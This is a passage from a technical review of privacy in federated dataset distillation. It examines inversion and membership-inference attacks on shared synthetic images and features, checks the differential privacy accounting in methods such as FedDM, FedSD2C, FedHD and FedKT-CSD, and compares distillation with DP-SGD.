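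A server that trains on distilled sets needs the images themselves. Adding the third cat from one client to the third cat from another would produce something like a double exposure. In symbols, the server looks for weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{c}\sum_{j} \ell(w, s_j^{(c)}),$$

where $s_j^{(c)}$ is synthetic image $j$ from client $c$. The losses add up across clients, but the loss is not a linear function of the image, so the sum of the images is not enough to calculate it. Each client could compute the gradient on its own synthetic images and let the protocol add the gradients. But then the clients would have to send a gradient at every training step, and the server would lose the freedom to train by itself on the images.

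Clients can also combine their images through a sum. Each client places its images in certain slots of a long list and fills the other slots with zeros, so the sum of the lists contains every client's images. If the clients choose their slots secretly at random, the server can't tell from the slots who sent which image. But it still sees every image in full, and details such as the scanner or the staining may reveal which hospital an image came from.

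In some designs, the sum of the clients' contributions is useful in itself. In *Secure Federated Data Distillation*, the server creates a single synthetic set from random values and sends it to every client. Each client adjusts the images by gradient matching on its own records and returns its version. The server averages the versions pixel by pixel, sends out the result, and repeats the process until accuracy stops improving. Averaging makes sense because every client's version of an image starts from the same pixels. With five clients and ten images per class on CIFAR-10, networks trained on the result reached 43.65 per cent accuracy, compared with 44.29 when the data were distilled in one place. The biggest loss was on a set of German traffic signs, where 50 images per class gave 71.1 per cent instead of 75.6. The clients all had similar data in these tests.

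*Overcoming Data and Model heterogeneities in Decentralized Federated Learning via Synthetic Anchors* (Huang, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) introduces DESA, a method without a central server that also uses averaging. Each client distils its data by distribution matching and shares the images with its neighbours. By default, the method then averages the images across clients. Huang and colleagues chose averaging because earlier work found that mixing data this way makes models fairer. Neighbours can still see the individual images, although a secure sum could hide them. Methods in which clients send sums of features for each class, such as the one in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, are already additive.

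A secure sum protects a client only if other clients contribute to it. If only one hospital has cases of a rare tumour, the sum for that class is that hospital's own contribution. When there are only two clients, each can subtract its own message from the total and obtain the other's. CAMELYON16, one of the datasets that Jing and colleagues use, comes from two medical centres. Like any exact average, the sum can also reveal that a record is somewhere in the federation.

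### Inverting updates to a shared set

*Secure Federated Data Distillation* does not use secure aggregation, so its server receives each client's updated synthetic set separately. The paper shows that this is dangerous, because the server can compare the set it sent with the one it got back, and the difference depends on the private images the client used in that step. The server starts from random images, calculates how they would have changed the synthetic set, and adjusts them until the change matches the client's. This is gradient inversion with an extra step, since the server matches changes to synthetic pixels instead of changes to weights.

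The designers made the test easy for the attacker by removing the network's pooling layers, replacing its ReLU units with smoother sigmoid ones, and giving the server the clients' starting weights. The table shows the mean squared error between the normalised private and recovered images.

| Dataset | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 1.92 |
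| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.71 | 2.02 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.73 | 1.84 |

If the images were normalised so that pixels have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a blank image of the average colour has an error of about 1, and random noise has an error of about 2. By that standard, the undefended attack recovered a good deal from handwritten digits and less from colour photographs. With the defence, the errors on the colour images were close to those of random noise, so the attack apparently recovered nothing from them.

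In this defence, the client moves a share $\varepsilon$ of each photograph's label to several classes chosen at random, so a label of 100 per cent cat might become 70 per cent cat and 10 per cent each truck, frog and ship. The server does not have the mixture and therefore simulates the wrong update. Accuracy changed by between −1.11 and +0.28 points compared with centralised distillation.

The method has "label differential privacy" in its name, but its $\varepsilon$ is the share of the label that moves, and the paper gives no calculated privacy guarantee. The protection depends on the server not knowing a few numbers. Some gradient attacks search for the label and the image together, and a server could search for the mixture in the same way. The paper includes no test of such an attack, no membership test, and no attack on the finished synthetic set, which is what the system produces for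 others to use.

### FedSD2C: likeness and membership

In FedSD2C, every synthetic image comes from a single private patch. The client crops patches from each of its images and selects the one its own model classifies with the lowest loss. It then keeps the best of these patches in each class, usually 50. A low loss may mean that a patch is typical, or that the model has memorised it, since the model trained on those images for 200 passes.

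The client then uses a Fourier transform to split each patch into amplitude, which describes how strong each pattern of light and dark is, and phase, which describes where the patterns lie. By default, it keeps the phase and replaces 80 per cent of the amplitude with amplitude from another image or from noise. A pretrained autoencoder compresses the altered patch into a short code. The client adjusts the codes over 50 steps so that the decoded patches have features similar to those of the originals, then uploads the codes. The server decodes them and trains on the resulting images.

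Zhang and colleagues considered an honest-but-curious server that tries to reconstruct the client's data. They treated each decoded image as the server's reconstruction and measured its similarity to the private patch, without running an attack. The table shows some of their results with a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In the two rows with Gaussian noise, the client adds noise to the codes instead of changing the amplitude. FedMix averages pairs of real images.

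| Protection | Accuracy | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | – | – |
| 10% of amplitude replaced | 50.6% | 23.5 dB | 0.73 |
| 80% of amplitude replaced | 47.5% | 16.4 dB | 0.51 |
| Gaussian noise, weaker | 46.7% | 24.8 dB | 0.86 |
| Gaussian noise, stronger | 38.1% | 20.3 dB | 0.76 |
| FedMix | 37.8% | 16.9 dB | 0.59 |

Replacing the amplitude gave the best accuracy among the protected versions and the lowest similarity. But the comparison favours it, because PSNR is very sensitive to the changes in brightness and contrast that this produces. Zhang and colleagues keep the phase because it carries most of what makes a picture recognisable. An SSIM of 0.51 is also far above the score of unrelated images, which is near 0. In an appendix, they replace the Fourier transform with a wavelet transform. On Tiny ImageNet, this lowered the SSIM from 0.36 to 0.15 and reduced accuracy by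 less than one point.

A curious server could try to improve the decoded image, for example by keeping the phase and replacing the altered amplitude with the average amplitude of public photographs, or by training a network on public images to undo the whole procedure. Testing either attack would indicate the risk better than measuring the likeness of an unrepaired image. Zhang and colleagues also argue that someone who intercepts the codes could not use them without knowing about the autoencoder, but the default autoencoder is the public one from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

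Their membership test is more informative. They ran an improved version of LiRA on a model trained on the client's uploaded images, and used the selected private images as targets because these are the most exposed. The attack identified 20.13 per cent of them at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, compared with 22.81 per cent when clients shared their trained models instead. Zhang and colleagues conclude that FedSD2C adds no privacy risk compared with sharing models.

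That conclusion is reasonable for the records tested, but a detection rate 200 times higher than chance still indicates weak protection. The two methods differ by less than three points, and there is no measure of uncertainty for that difference. The attack also used only a model trained on the synthetic images. The server's best evidence is the decoded images themselves, one of which came from the suspected record, and it could compare them with that record directly. The test did not cover the images that the client left out. FedSD2C probably exposes those much less, whereas a shared model may have memorised any of them.

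### The comparison with gradients and predictions

Zhang and colleagues used the same client data and the same attack to compare distilled images with finished models, but in ordinary federated learning clients send updates in every round. Neither their study nor FedHD, DESA or *Secure Federated Data Distillation* tested attacks on both gradients and distilled sets from the same client.

The separate results cannot fill this gap. Attacks on gradients recover anywhere from almost nothing to nearly all of the data, depending on the network, while tests of distilled sets mostly measure whether an example was in the training data, not whether images can be recovered. Even attacks on ordinary updates are hard to compare. *Theoretically Understanding Data Reconstruction Leakage in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that their performance is unstable, and bounds the reconstruction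 error mathematically to rank attacks without relying on single runs.

A fair experiment would run both methods on the same private records, including the same canaries, until they reach the same accuracy. The attacker would see everything the server sees, which is all the updates from one method and all the distilled sets from the other. Each method should face the strongest available attack, including attacks on the synthetic images themselves. Traffic need not differ much, since the images in FedDM's CIFAR-10 experiment took almost as many numbers to send as the weights would have.

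The experiment should also include secure aggregation, because a careful operator who shares updates would use it. The server would then see only the sum of the clients' updates, but it would still see each client's distilled set. A distilled set could therefore reveal less than an individual gradient and still be riskier to share than securely aggregated updates.

In some methods, clients share only their predictions on a public dataset. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) shows that these predictions also leak private information. The server averages a client's predicted probabilities over public images to estimate which classes the client has most of, because the client's model tends to give those classes higher probabilities. With ten clients on CIFAR-10 and moderately uneven data, the divergence between the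 estimated and true class shares was about 0.1, compared with 0.66 for a random guess. To test whether a client trained on a particular record, the server adds the record to the public dataset and compares the client's prediction with those of copies of its model, which the server trains on the client's other predictions. In the most exposed system, this found 19.42 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent when the clients had similar data, and 3.74 per cent when their data were very uneven. On FashionMNIST, it found less than 1 per cent. Shi and colleagues think that predictions leak less than ordinary updates do, but they base this on published figures from different experiments.

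### The tissue-slide methods

Unlike the methods that distil images, FedHD distils numerical features of image patches. A pretrained network first turns each patch of a slide into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The client fits a Gaussian mixture to sort the patches into 16 groups, and calculates the mean and covariance of each group. It then starts with 1,000 synthetic patches made of random numbers and adjusts them until the means and covariances of their groups are close to those of the real groups. The synthetic patches are turned into images only on request.

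Starting from random numbers avoids the leak from private starting records, but the averages cover only one slide, and therefore one person. The 16 means and covariances contain about 8.4 million separate numbers, more than the 1 million in a synthetic slide, so the match cannot be exact. The synthetic slide is still meant to describe one patient's tissue in as much detail as possible. The argument that a small upload protects privacy does not apply either. For a client with 313 training slides, sending one synthetic slide for each takes 1.19 gigabytes, compared with about 39 megabytes for ten synthetic slides.

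Jing and colleagues say that the synthetic features are "non-invertible" and offer "strong privacy guarantees", but they cite no evidence. FedHD includes a generator that turns the features back into realistic patches for doctors to inspect. The client trains this generator on its own patches, partly by penalising differences between the rebuilt and the real ones. The generator shows that a network can produce plausible tissue images from the features, but it does not prove that the features can be inverted, because the images may not match any patient's tissue. The server does not have the client's generator, but it could train its own on public slides, and at least two of the four feature extractors in the FedHD experiments are public.

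They then ran LiRA on the rebuilt images instead of the features. For each client, they distilled 80 per cent of the training slides and kept the other 20 per cent as non-members. The attack compared the rebuilt patches with real ones. The table shows its AUC in per cent, with the highest and average values presumably taken over the clients.

| Dataset | FedWSIDD, highest | FedWSIDD, average | FedHD, highest | FedHD, average |
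|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 | 52.9 | 52.7 | 51.8 | 51.5 |
| CAMELYON17 | 57.6 | 54.2 | 56.7 | 53.0 |
| TCGA-IDH | 60.1 | 56.1 | 54.7 | 52.3 |

Jing and colleagues conclude that rebuilding the images adds no material leak and that FedHD preserves strong membership privacy. The first conclusion fits the test, but the second does not follow from it, because the server receives the features, and rebuilding images from them may lose details that identify a slide. The test is closer to what the server sees for FedWSIDD, which sends images. FedWSIDD's highest score was 60.1, on TCGA-IDH.

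The server could attack the features directly, without a generator or shadow models. It would run a suspected patient's slide through each of the four extractors, calculate the means and covariances of the 16 groups, and look for a synthetic slide with similar values. If FedHD works as intended, one synthetic slide should fit that patient much better than the rest, and better distillation should make the fit closer.

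The scores also come from small samples. The larger CAMELYON16 centre has 169 training slides, which would give 135 members and 34 non-members. If the attack scored whole slides, chance would typically move the AUC up or down by five or six points, more than most of the differences in the table. The lowest false positive rate above zero would be 1 in 34, or about 3 per cent, so a rate of 0.1 per cent would be impossible to measure. Scoring individual patches would give many more trials, but patches from the same slide are not independent.

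CAMELYON17 has five slides from each patient. Jing and colleagues kept each patient's slides together when they measured accuracy, but they do not say whether they did so for the attack. If they split the slides at random, almost every "non-member" slide came from a patient who had other slides among the members. Slides from the same patient may look alike, so the attack could label a non-member slide as a member because it resembles that patient's other slides. This would count as a false positive and make the attack seem weaker.

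### How the claim is cited

Papers on federated learning often support the privacy claim with citations instead of tests. In the DESA paper, Huang and colleagues write that recent studies "have justified that data distillation also preserves privacy", and cite Dong and colleagues together with "Carlini et al., 2022b". That second citation is *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, which rebuts Dong and colleagues. If they meant 2022a, that paper introduced LiRA and does not support the claim either.

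Huang and colleagues tested DESA on five collections of digits held by five clients. Their attack on the clients' trained models did no better than guessing, either on a client's own records or on those of the other clients. The same attack succeeded against models trained on one client's data alone and against ordinary federated averaging. But in DESA a client's model also trains directly on that client's real records, so distillation cannot explain why those records were hard to detect. The cause must be something else in the training, such as the additional loss terms. Huang and colleagues did not attack the synthetic images, which each client sends to its neighbours.

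They also argue that attacks based on predictions do not apply, because clients share predictions only on synthetic images. Shi and colleagues tested a similar situation, in which a cautious client refuses to give predictions on the suspected record. The server trained a copy of the client's model on its other predictions and queried the copy instead. This attack identified 4.53 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, much weaker than the direct attack but better than chance.

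In the FedSD2C paper, Zhang and colleagues cite Dong and colleagues as evidence that distillation helps against membership inference and model inversion, but they do not cite the rebuttal. They note in the same passage that no earlier research had run these attacks using only distilled data and labels. They also cite a study for the claim that sharing a core-set resists membership inference, although a server that receives unaltered private records already knows that they were in the data.

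*Secure Federated Data Distillation* describes, without a citation, the synthetic datasets in earlier federated methods as "proved for privacy protection". Dong and colleagues proved a limit only on what the trained model reveals, not on what a server can learn from the synthetic images.

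## Adding differential privacy to distilled data

To provably limit what the server can learn from a distilled set, the client has to add random noise before sending it. The $m/n$ bound by Dong and colleagues involves no such noise, so it gives no protection against a server that holds the images. Several groups have added noise during distillation, and the accuracy they keep depends largely on where they add it.

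### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

Differential privacy requires an algorithm $A$ to have almost the same output distribution on any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limiting the difference. The literature defines "neighbouring" in two ways. Under add/remove, $D'$ has one record more or fewer than $D$. Under replacement, $D'$ is the same size as $D$ but has one record swapped for another, so the guarantee hides what a record contains but not how many records there are.

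The amount of noise depends on how far one record can move the result. For a calculation $f$, this distance is the sensitivity,

$$\Delta = \max_{D, D'} \|f(D) - f(D')\|,$$

where the maximum runs over all neighbouring pairs, including ones that nobody expects to meet in practice. It would be infinite for an average of unlimited numbers, so private algorithms first clip each record's contribution, which means shortening any vector longer than a fixed length. If the clipped vectors have length at most 1, replacing one of $n$ moves their average by at most $2/n$.

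The Gaussian mechanism releases $f(D)$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every coordinate. For $\varepsilon$ below 1, it is enough to choose

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The output follows a bell curve with or without the record, and the centres of the two curves are at most $\Delta$ apart. When $\sigma$ is several times $\Delta$, the curves have similar heights almost everywhere. The ratio of their heights exceeds $e^\varepsilon$ far out in the tails, and $\delta$ allows for those rare outputs. The analytic Gaussian mechanism, a more exact calibration, also works for larger $\varepsilon$.

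### Noise in an average

Suppose a client averages $n$ feature vectors, each with 128 numbers and length at most 1, and chooses $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. The square root in the formula is 4.84, so $\sigma$ is 9.7 times the sensitivity.

With 5,000 records, the sensitivity is 0.0004 and $\sigma$ is 0.0039. Noise on 128 coordinates has a typical length of $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$ times $\sigma$, or about 0.04. This is small compared with the average, which can have a length of up to 1. With 50 records, the sensitivity and $\sigma$ are a hundred times larger, so the noise has a length of about 4.4 and the server would receive a vector that is nearly all noise.

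The length of the noise is about $219/n$ for a class of $n$ images. This is 0.4 for the average class in the FedDM experiment, which has about 550 images, and 73 for the medical centre with three slides in a class. The analytic calibration reduces these figures by about a quarter, which does not help the small classes much. The noise also grows with the number of features, and the 2,048 features of a typical distillation network would make it four times as long.

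A client with small classes therefore has few good options. It can accept a larger $\varepsilon$, which weakens the privacy guarantee, or use a shorter feature vector. It can pool its sums with those of other clients, so that the noise has to hide one record among thousands. Or it can send nothing for its rarest classes. Averaging already protects large classes to some extent, so small ones, such as a rare disease with a few cases, need the added protection most. The noise also distorts these small classes most.

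### Repeated releases and later computation

Each further release of the same data increases the privacy loss. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons and the deltas each add up. For many releases, advanced composition gives a tighter bound, in which the total epsilon grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases. In Xiong and colleagues' appendix, $R$ rounds that are each $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private have a total epsilon of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{R \log(1/\delta')}$ and a total delta of $R\delta + \delta'$.

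The square root arises because a server can average out fresh noise, reducing it by a factor of about 4.5 over 20 rounds. To keep the original guarantee, the client has to make the noise in each round 4.5 times as large. In the example with 5,000 records, the length of the noise rises from 0.04 to 0.2.

Under parallel composition, privacy losses do not add up across releases made from separate sets of records. If ten clients hold different records and each makes one release with $\varepsilon = 1$, each record is used in only one release, so the whole system has $\varepsilon = 1$.

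Anything computed from a private output stays private. Suppose the server applies some function $g$ to the output. The result lands in a set $O$ exactly when the original output lands in $g^{-1}(O)$, the set of outputs that $g$ sends into $O$. The definition already limits the probability of that event, so

$$\Pr[g(A(D)) \in O] = \Pr[A(D) \in g^{-1}(O)] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in g^{-1}(O)] + \delta.$$

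This post-processing property is convenient for distillation because, once the distilled set is private, the server can train any number of models on it or publish it without weakening the guarantee. The guarantee holds only if $g$ does not use the private records again. It therefore does not cover a client that starts its synthetic images from private photographs, or that distils ten sets and sends the one that scores best on its own data.

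### Noise on the gradients of the synthetic images

The standard way to train a network privately is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient for each record in a batch separately, clips each gradient to a maximum length $C$, sums them, adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, and divides by the batch size. Here $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier, the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the most that one record can add to the sum.

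FedDM's private version uses the same procedure on pixels instead of weights. This is possible because the loss gradient splits into one term per record. If $\bar h(\mathcal{S})$ is the average feature vector of the synthetic images, $J$ describes how it changes with the pixels (with constants absorbed), and $B$ is a batch of private images from one class, the gradient is

$$J\Big(\bar h(\mathcal{S}) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)\Big) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \underbrace{J\big(\bar h(\mathcal{S}) - h(x)\big)}_{\tilde g(x)}.$$

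Each private image appears only in its own $\tilde g(x)$. Clip these terms one by one, and the DP-SGD guarantee carries over.

The proof correctly treats the gradient as an average over records, but the printed algorithm clips only after the averaging. In the 2022 preprint, Xiong and colleagues clip the gradient of the whole class batch to length $C$ and then add noise with standard deviation $\sigma C/|B|$. The version published in 2023 moves the private algorithm to an appendix but keeps the same two lines.

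Whether the client clips each record's gradient or only the batch gradient could make a large difference. With $C = 5$, a batch of 256 and $\sigma = 1$, the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.02. With per-record clipping, adding or removing one image changes the averaged gradient by at most 0.02. If the client clips only the batch gradient, one extreme image could in principle reverse a gradient of length 5, a change of 10. The noise is then 512 times too small for the worst case, which differential privacy has to cover.

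The two procedures give identical results whenever no single record's gradient is longer than $C$, so the experiments may have come close to what the theorem assumes. The code may also clip correctly, but the algorithm as printed does not, so it lacks the guarantee.

A second difficulty in turning the noise into an epsilon is that the theorem by Xiong and colleagues, which requires $\sigma \ge \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon}$, applies only if $Tq^2 \le \varepsilon/2$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $q$ the share of the records in each batch. FedDM takes 1,000 steps per round with batches of 256 images from each class. The table applies both conditions to the three noise levels in the experiments, with $\delta = 0.00001$.

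| Noise multiplier $\sigma$ | Epsilon by the formula, per round | Smallest class for which the formula applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | about 2,400 images |
| 3 | 2.6 | about 7,200 images |
| 5 | 0.9 | about 11,900 images |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and a client in the experiment had about 550 of them. At the two higher noise levels, even a client holding the entire dataset could not have met the condition. For a class of 550 images at $\sigma = 5$, standard accounting for per-record clipping suggests an epsilon of roughly 16 per round and roughly 140 over 20 rounds.

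The preprint plots accuracy at three noise levels but doesn't report epsilon for any of them, so the accuracy of private FedDM at a given epsilon is unknown. FedDM beat the methods that send weights at every noise level, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that it is better under the same guarantee. But they gave all the methods the same $\sigma$, which doesn't give them the same epsilon. In DP-SGD, epsilon grows with $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, where $q$ is the fraction of the data sampled at each step and $T$ is the number of steps. A client that trains a network samples 256 of its 5,000 images at each step, for 200 to 400 steps. A FedDM client samples 256 images from a class of 550, for 1,000 steps. If the private runs kept the usual settings, FedDM's epsilon per round was 15 to 20 times that of the other methods.

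The published theorem also requires the synthetic images to start from random noise, as they do in the appendix's private algorithm. The preprint started from real images by default, so private photographs would have entered the synthetic data before the first noisy step, outside the guarantee.

*DistDD* (Wang and Wang, 2024) uses gradient matching. Clients send the server gradients computed on their own records, and the server adjusts a shared synthetic set to produce similar gradients. In the private version, each client clips each record's gradient and adds noise before sending, so the distilled set is post-processing and keeps the same privacy guarantee. Accuracy fell sharply once the noise multiplier passed 0.01. At 0.01, the noise is only a hundredth of the most one record can contribute, which gives almost no privacy over 500 rounds. The experiment therefore found no setting that was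 both private and useful.

### Noise on the averages

Distribution matching uses the private data only through average features, so a client could add noise to the averages once and then optimise for any number of steps. DP-MERF, which Harder, Adamczewski and Park introduced in 2021, works this way. It averages one fixed set of random features over the private data, adds Gaussian noise, and fits synthetic data to the noisy averages.

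Ordinary distribution matching draws a new network at every step, so its privacy budget would have to cover thousands of averages. DP-MERF needs only one, but its features are random and numerous, which makes the noise vector long and the summary crude. Chen and Vikalo (2023), in *Federated Learning in Non IID Settings*, propose FedDPMS, in which clients also share differentially private averages. FedDPMS uses these averages to create synthetic data that clients add to their own.

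*Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, from July 2026, replaces random features with a public pretrained autoencoder. In its method, FedKT-CSD, each client encodes every image as 128 numbers and clips the code to a length $R$. For each class, the client separately sums the codes and their outer products (the tables of all pairwise products within a code). Secure aggregation reveals only the totals across clients to the server. The server adds noise to both totals and calculates a mean and covariance for each class. It then draws new codes from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance and decodes them into images. The method requires no optimisation on private data, and each client uploads once.

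The paper varies epsilon on ImageNette, with about 950 images per class:

| Epsilon | Accuracy on ImageNette |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 25% |
| 10 | about 62% |
| No noise | about 65% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes between $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 5$. Half of the budget goes to each sum, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the average code gets $\varepsilon = 0.5$, as in the worked example, where the noise for a class of 950 would be about a quarter as long as the longest possible average. Increasing the length of the codes from 128 to 512 numbers reduced accuracy at $\varepsilon = 10$ from 61 to 39 per cent.

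The noise should distort the covariance far more than the average code. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the noise on the average code has a length of only about $0.02R$ for a class of this size. The noise on the average table of products has a total size of about $0.25R^2$, while the table itself could reach $R^2$ only if all the codes were identical. With varied codes, the table is much smaller, perhaps smaller than the noise. Surprisingly, accuracy drops by only three points. The class averages may account for most of the accuracy, and a run without the covariance would test this.

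The paper compares FedKT-CSD with other private generators at $\varepsilon = 10$. The table gives accuracy on satellite images (EuroSAT) and blood cells (BloodMNIST), which are unlike the everyday photographs used to train the autoencoder. "Central" means one party holds all the data, and "federated" means 20 clients each run the method on their own share.

| Method | EuroSAT, central | EuroSAT, federated | BloodMNIST, central | BloodMNIST, federated |
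|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | 33.7% | 22.4% | 49.4% | 39.6% |
| DP-NTK | 38.6% | 19.8% | 50.1% | 48.8% |
| DP-Kernel | 47.9% | 28.4% | 61.4% | 52.6% |
| Diffusion model fine-tuned with DP-SGD | 84.6% | 31.6% | 80.1% | 19.8% |
| FedKT-CSD | – | 80.7% | – | 74.8% |

DP-NTK and DP-Kernel, like DP-MERF, match noisy feature averages. The fine-tuned diffusion model outperforms FedKT-CSD when one party holds all the data, but its performance collapses when the data is split equally among 20 clients and each must protect its own records.

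The federated columns mix two kinds of protection, however. In the rival methods, each client adds its own noise, so the guarantee holds against the server. FedKT-CSD's server sees the exact totals and adds the noise itself, so its guarantee holds against people who receive the synthetic images but not against the server. The paper leaves a remedy for future work, in which each client could add a share of the noise so that only the total contains the full amount. With 20 clients, each would add noise with $1/\sqrt{20}$ of the full standard deviation. If each added the full amount, the total noise would be about 4.5 times as large.

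The clipping length is supposed to depend only on the size of the code, as $3\sqrt{d}$, which is 33.9 for $d = 128$. But the paper lists 34.15, 24.45 and 21.90 for three autoencoders with codes of this size. The privacy guarantee still holds if these values came from public images, but if they came from the private codes, they reveal information about those codes that the guarantee does not cover.

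The membership attack scored an AUC of 0.501, but differential privacy at this epsilon permits a much stronger attack. An attacker who saw the noisy sums and knew every other record could reach an AUC of about 0.86 on the most exposed record the noise accounts for, and could detect that record 6 per cent of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The measured score is compatible with this because it is an average over ordinary images.

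### Distillation against DP-SGD

A client or server that needs only a classifier can train it with DP-SGD instead of using synthetic data. Carlini and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 in 2022, and Zhao and Zhang repeated the comparison in 2025 with stronger tests. The table lists their accuracy figures and FedKT-CSD's. The networks differ between rows.

| Method | Epsilon | Accuracy | Reported by |
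|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, published in 2020 | 2 | 64% | Carlini and colleagues |
| DP-SGD, published in 2022 | 2 | 66% | Carlini and colleagues |
| DP-SGD, same network as distribution matching | 8 | 61% | Carlini and colleagues |
| DP-SGD, same network, less noise | over 5,000 | 77% | Carlini and colleagues |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | about 44 million | 83.26% | Zhao and Zhang |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | about 180 million | 90.36% | Zhao and Zhang |
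| FedKT-CSD, with a public autoencoder | 10 | 73.8% | *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* |
| Distribution matching | none | 59% | Carlini and colleagues |
| Trajectory matching from public images | none | 80.42% | Zhao and Zhang |

The case for DP-SGD over distribution matching is strong. Two published DP-SGD runs were more accurate than distribution matching, with a proven epsilon of 2 and an attack advantage below 0.8 per cent. Distribution matching had no guarantee and a measured advantage of 1.06 per cent. Carlini and colleagues describe distribution matching as dominated along every dimension. That is true for these two runs, but their own DP-SGD model at $\varepsilon = 8$ had a higher measured advantage, 2.8 per cent, which they put within the margin of error.

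Trajectory matching from public images competes better with DP-SGD. It reached 80.42 per cent accuracy, and 0.18 per cent of mislabelled canaries were detectable at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The medium DP-SGD model reached 83.26 per cent accuracy with 0.40 per cent of canaries detectable, and took 0.4 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 39.7 times for trajectory matching. Zhao and Zhang conclude that DP-SGD has the better trade-off between privacy, accuracy and efficiency.

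DP-SGD was more accurate and much faster, but it did worse on the table's only measure of leakage. The rates correspond to about 32 detections in 8,000 trials for DP-SGD and about 14 for the other method, where guessing would give 8, so the gap is small but probably not pure chance.

The name is also misleading. Both DP-SGD models used a noise multiplier of 0.00625, so the noise was 1/160 of the most a single record could contribute, and an epsilon of 44 million provides no meaningful guarantee. Zhao and Zhang describe these models as heuristic baselines without provable guarantees. Any protection the medium model has must come mostly from clipping, which limits the influence of any unusual record, and from training for only 4 passes over the data instead of 200. The result shows that a heuristic needing little compute roughly matches one needing much more, but it is little help in estimating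 how much accuracy a real guarantee would sacrifice. The rows with an epsilon of 8 or less are a better guide, with 61 to 66 per cent accuracy compared with about 95 for ordinary training.

Both studies also assume that one party holds all 50,000 images. In a federation, a client that distrusts the server would have to run DP-SGD on its own few thousand records, where the noise does much more harm. The collapse of the fine-tuned diffusion model in the federated columns illustrates this risk. A distilled set can also train many networks with no further contact with the clients, whereas DP-SGD produces one model and each further run weakens the privacy guarantee.

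Still, DP-SGD lets an operator who wants more protection raise the noise and calculate the new epsilon, an advantage that accuracy figures don't measure. The only evidence that trajectory matching from public images is safe is that one attack failed, and a better attack could succeed. For a single classifier on pooled data, DP-SGD should be the default, and anyone who proposes distillation as a privacy measure should have to beat it at a stated epsilon. FedKT-CSD comes closest of these methods, at 73.8 per cent, although it benefits from a public autoencoder that the DP-SGD runs did not have.

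### Whose data the guarantee covers

An epsilon is hard to interpret without knowing the unit it protects. FedDM's theorem, FedKT-CSD and DP-SGD, as described here, all protect one record. To show what protecting more than one record would require, the worked example can use the hospital that distils 5,000 tissue patches from 20 patients, 250 from each, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 128 features unchanged.

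| Protected unit | Largest change to the average | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| One patient | 0.1 | 11 |
| The whole hospital | 2 | 219 |

The average has a length of at most 1, so only the first row leaves a usable result, and its guarantee gives a patient almost no protection. A record-level guarantee of $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$ for someone with $k$ records, so a patient with 250 patches gets an epsilon of 125 instead of 0.5.

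Protecting whole clients is realistic only when many of them contribute to one sum. With 2,200 phones, each sending one clipped vector, noise with a length of 0.1 would hide any single phone's contribution. Eight hospitals would need noise with a length of 27 to do the same. Hospitals can hope to protect patients by clipping each patient's total contribution and pooling the sums, but they can't hope to hide that a particular hospital contributed data.

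Parallel composition has a similar limitation. Ten clients with $\varepsilon = 1$ each make a system with $\varepsilon = 1$ for each record. But a patient treated at three of the hospitals appears in three releases, and for that person the epsilons add up to 3.

### What the guarantee says about reconstruction

Differential privacy also limits reconstruction. Suppose an attacker who never sees the distilled set, but knows everything else, could name a certain record correctly with probability $p$. Now replace the record with a blank one. The distilled set then contains nothing about the original, so seeing it cannot raise the attacker's chances above $p$. The real dataset and the one with the blank are neighbours under replacement, so in the real case the attacker succeeds with probability at most

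$$e^{\varepsilon}p + \delta.$$

If the record is one of a million equally likely images, $p$ is 0.000001. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the attacker's chance of recovering it is at most about one in 80,000. At $\varepsilon = 10$, where the guarantee against membership inference is practically meaningless, the limit is still only 2.2 per cent. A large epsilon can therefore offer real protection against an attacker trying to recover an unpredictable photograph.

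A guarantee with $\varepsilon = 10$ offers almost no protection for facts that are easy to guess. If a tumour is equally likely to have or lack a certain mutation, differential privacy limits an attacker's chance of guessing correctly to $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This limit is 73 per cent at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.995 per cent at $\varepsilon = 10$.

FedKT-CSD's main guarantee protects the image of a record within its class but treats labels and class counts as public, so it does not cover such facts at any epsilon when they are the class label. An appendix shows how to add noise to the counts as well, but the paper leaves measuring the loss of accuracy to future work. Without that noise, a server running FedKT-CSD on the brain tumour slides would learn exactly how many slides in the federation have the mutation.
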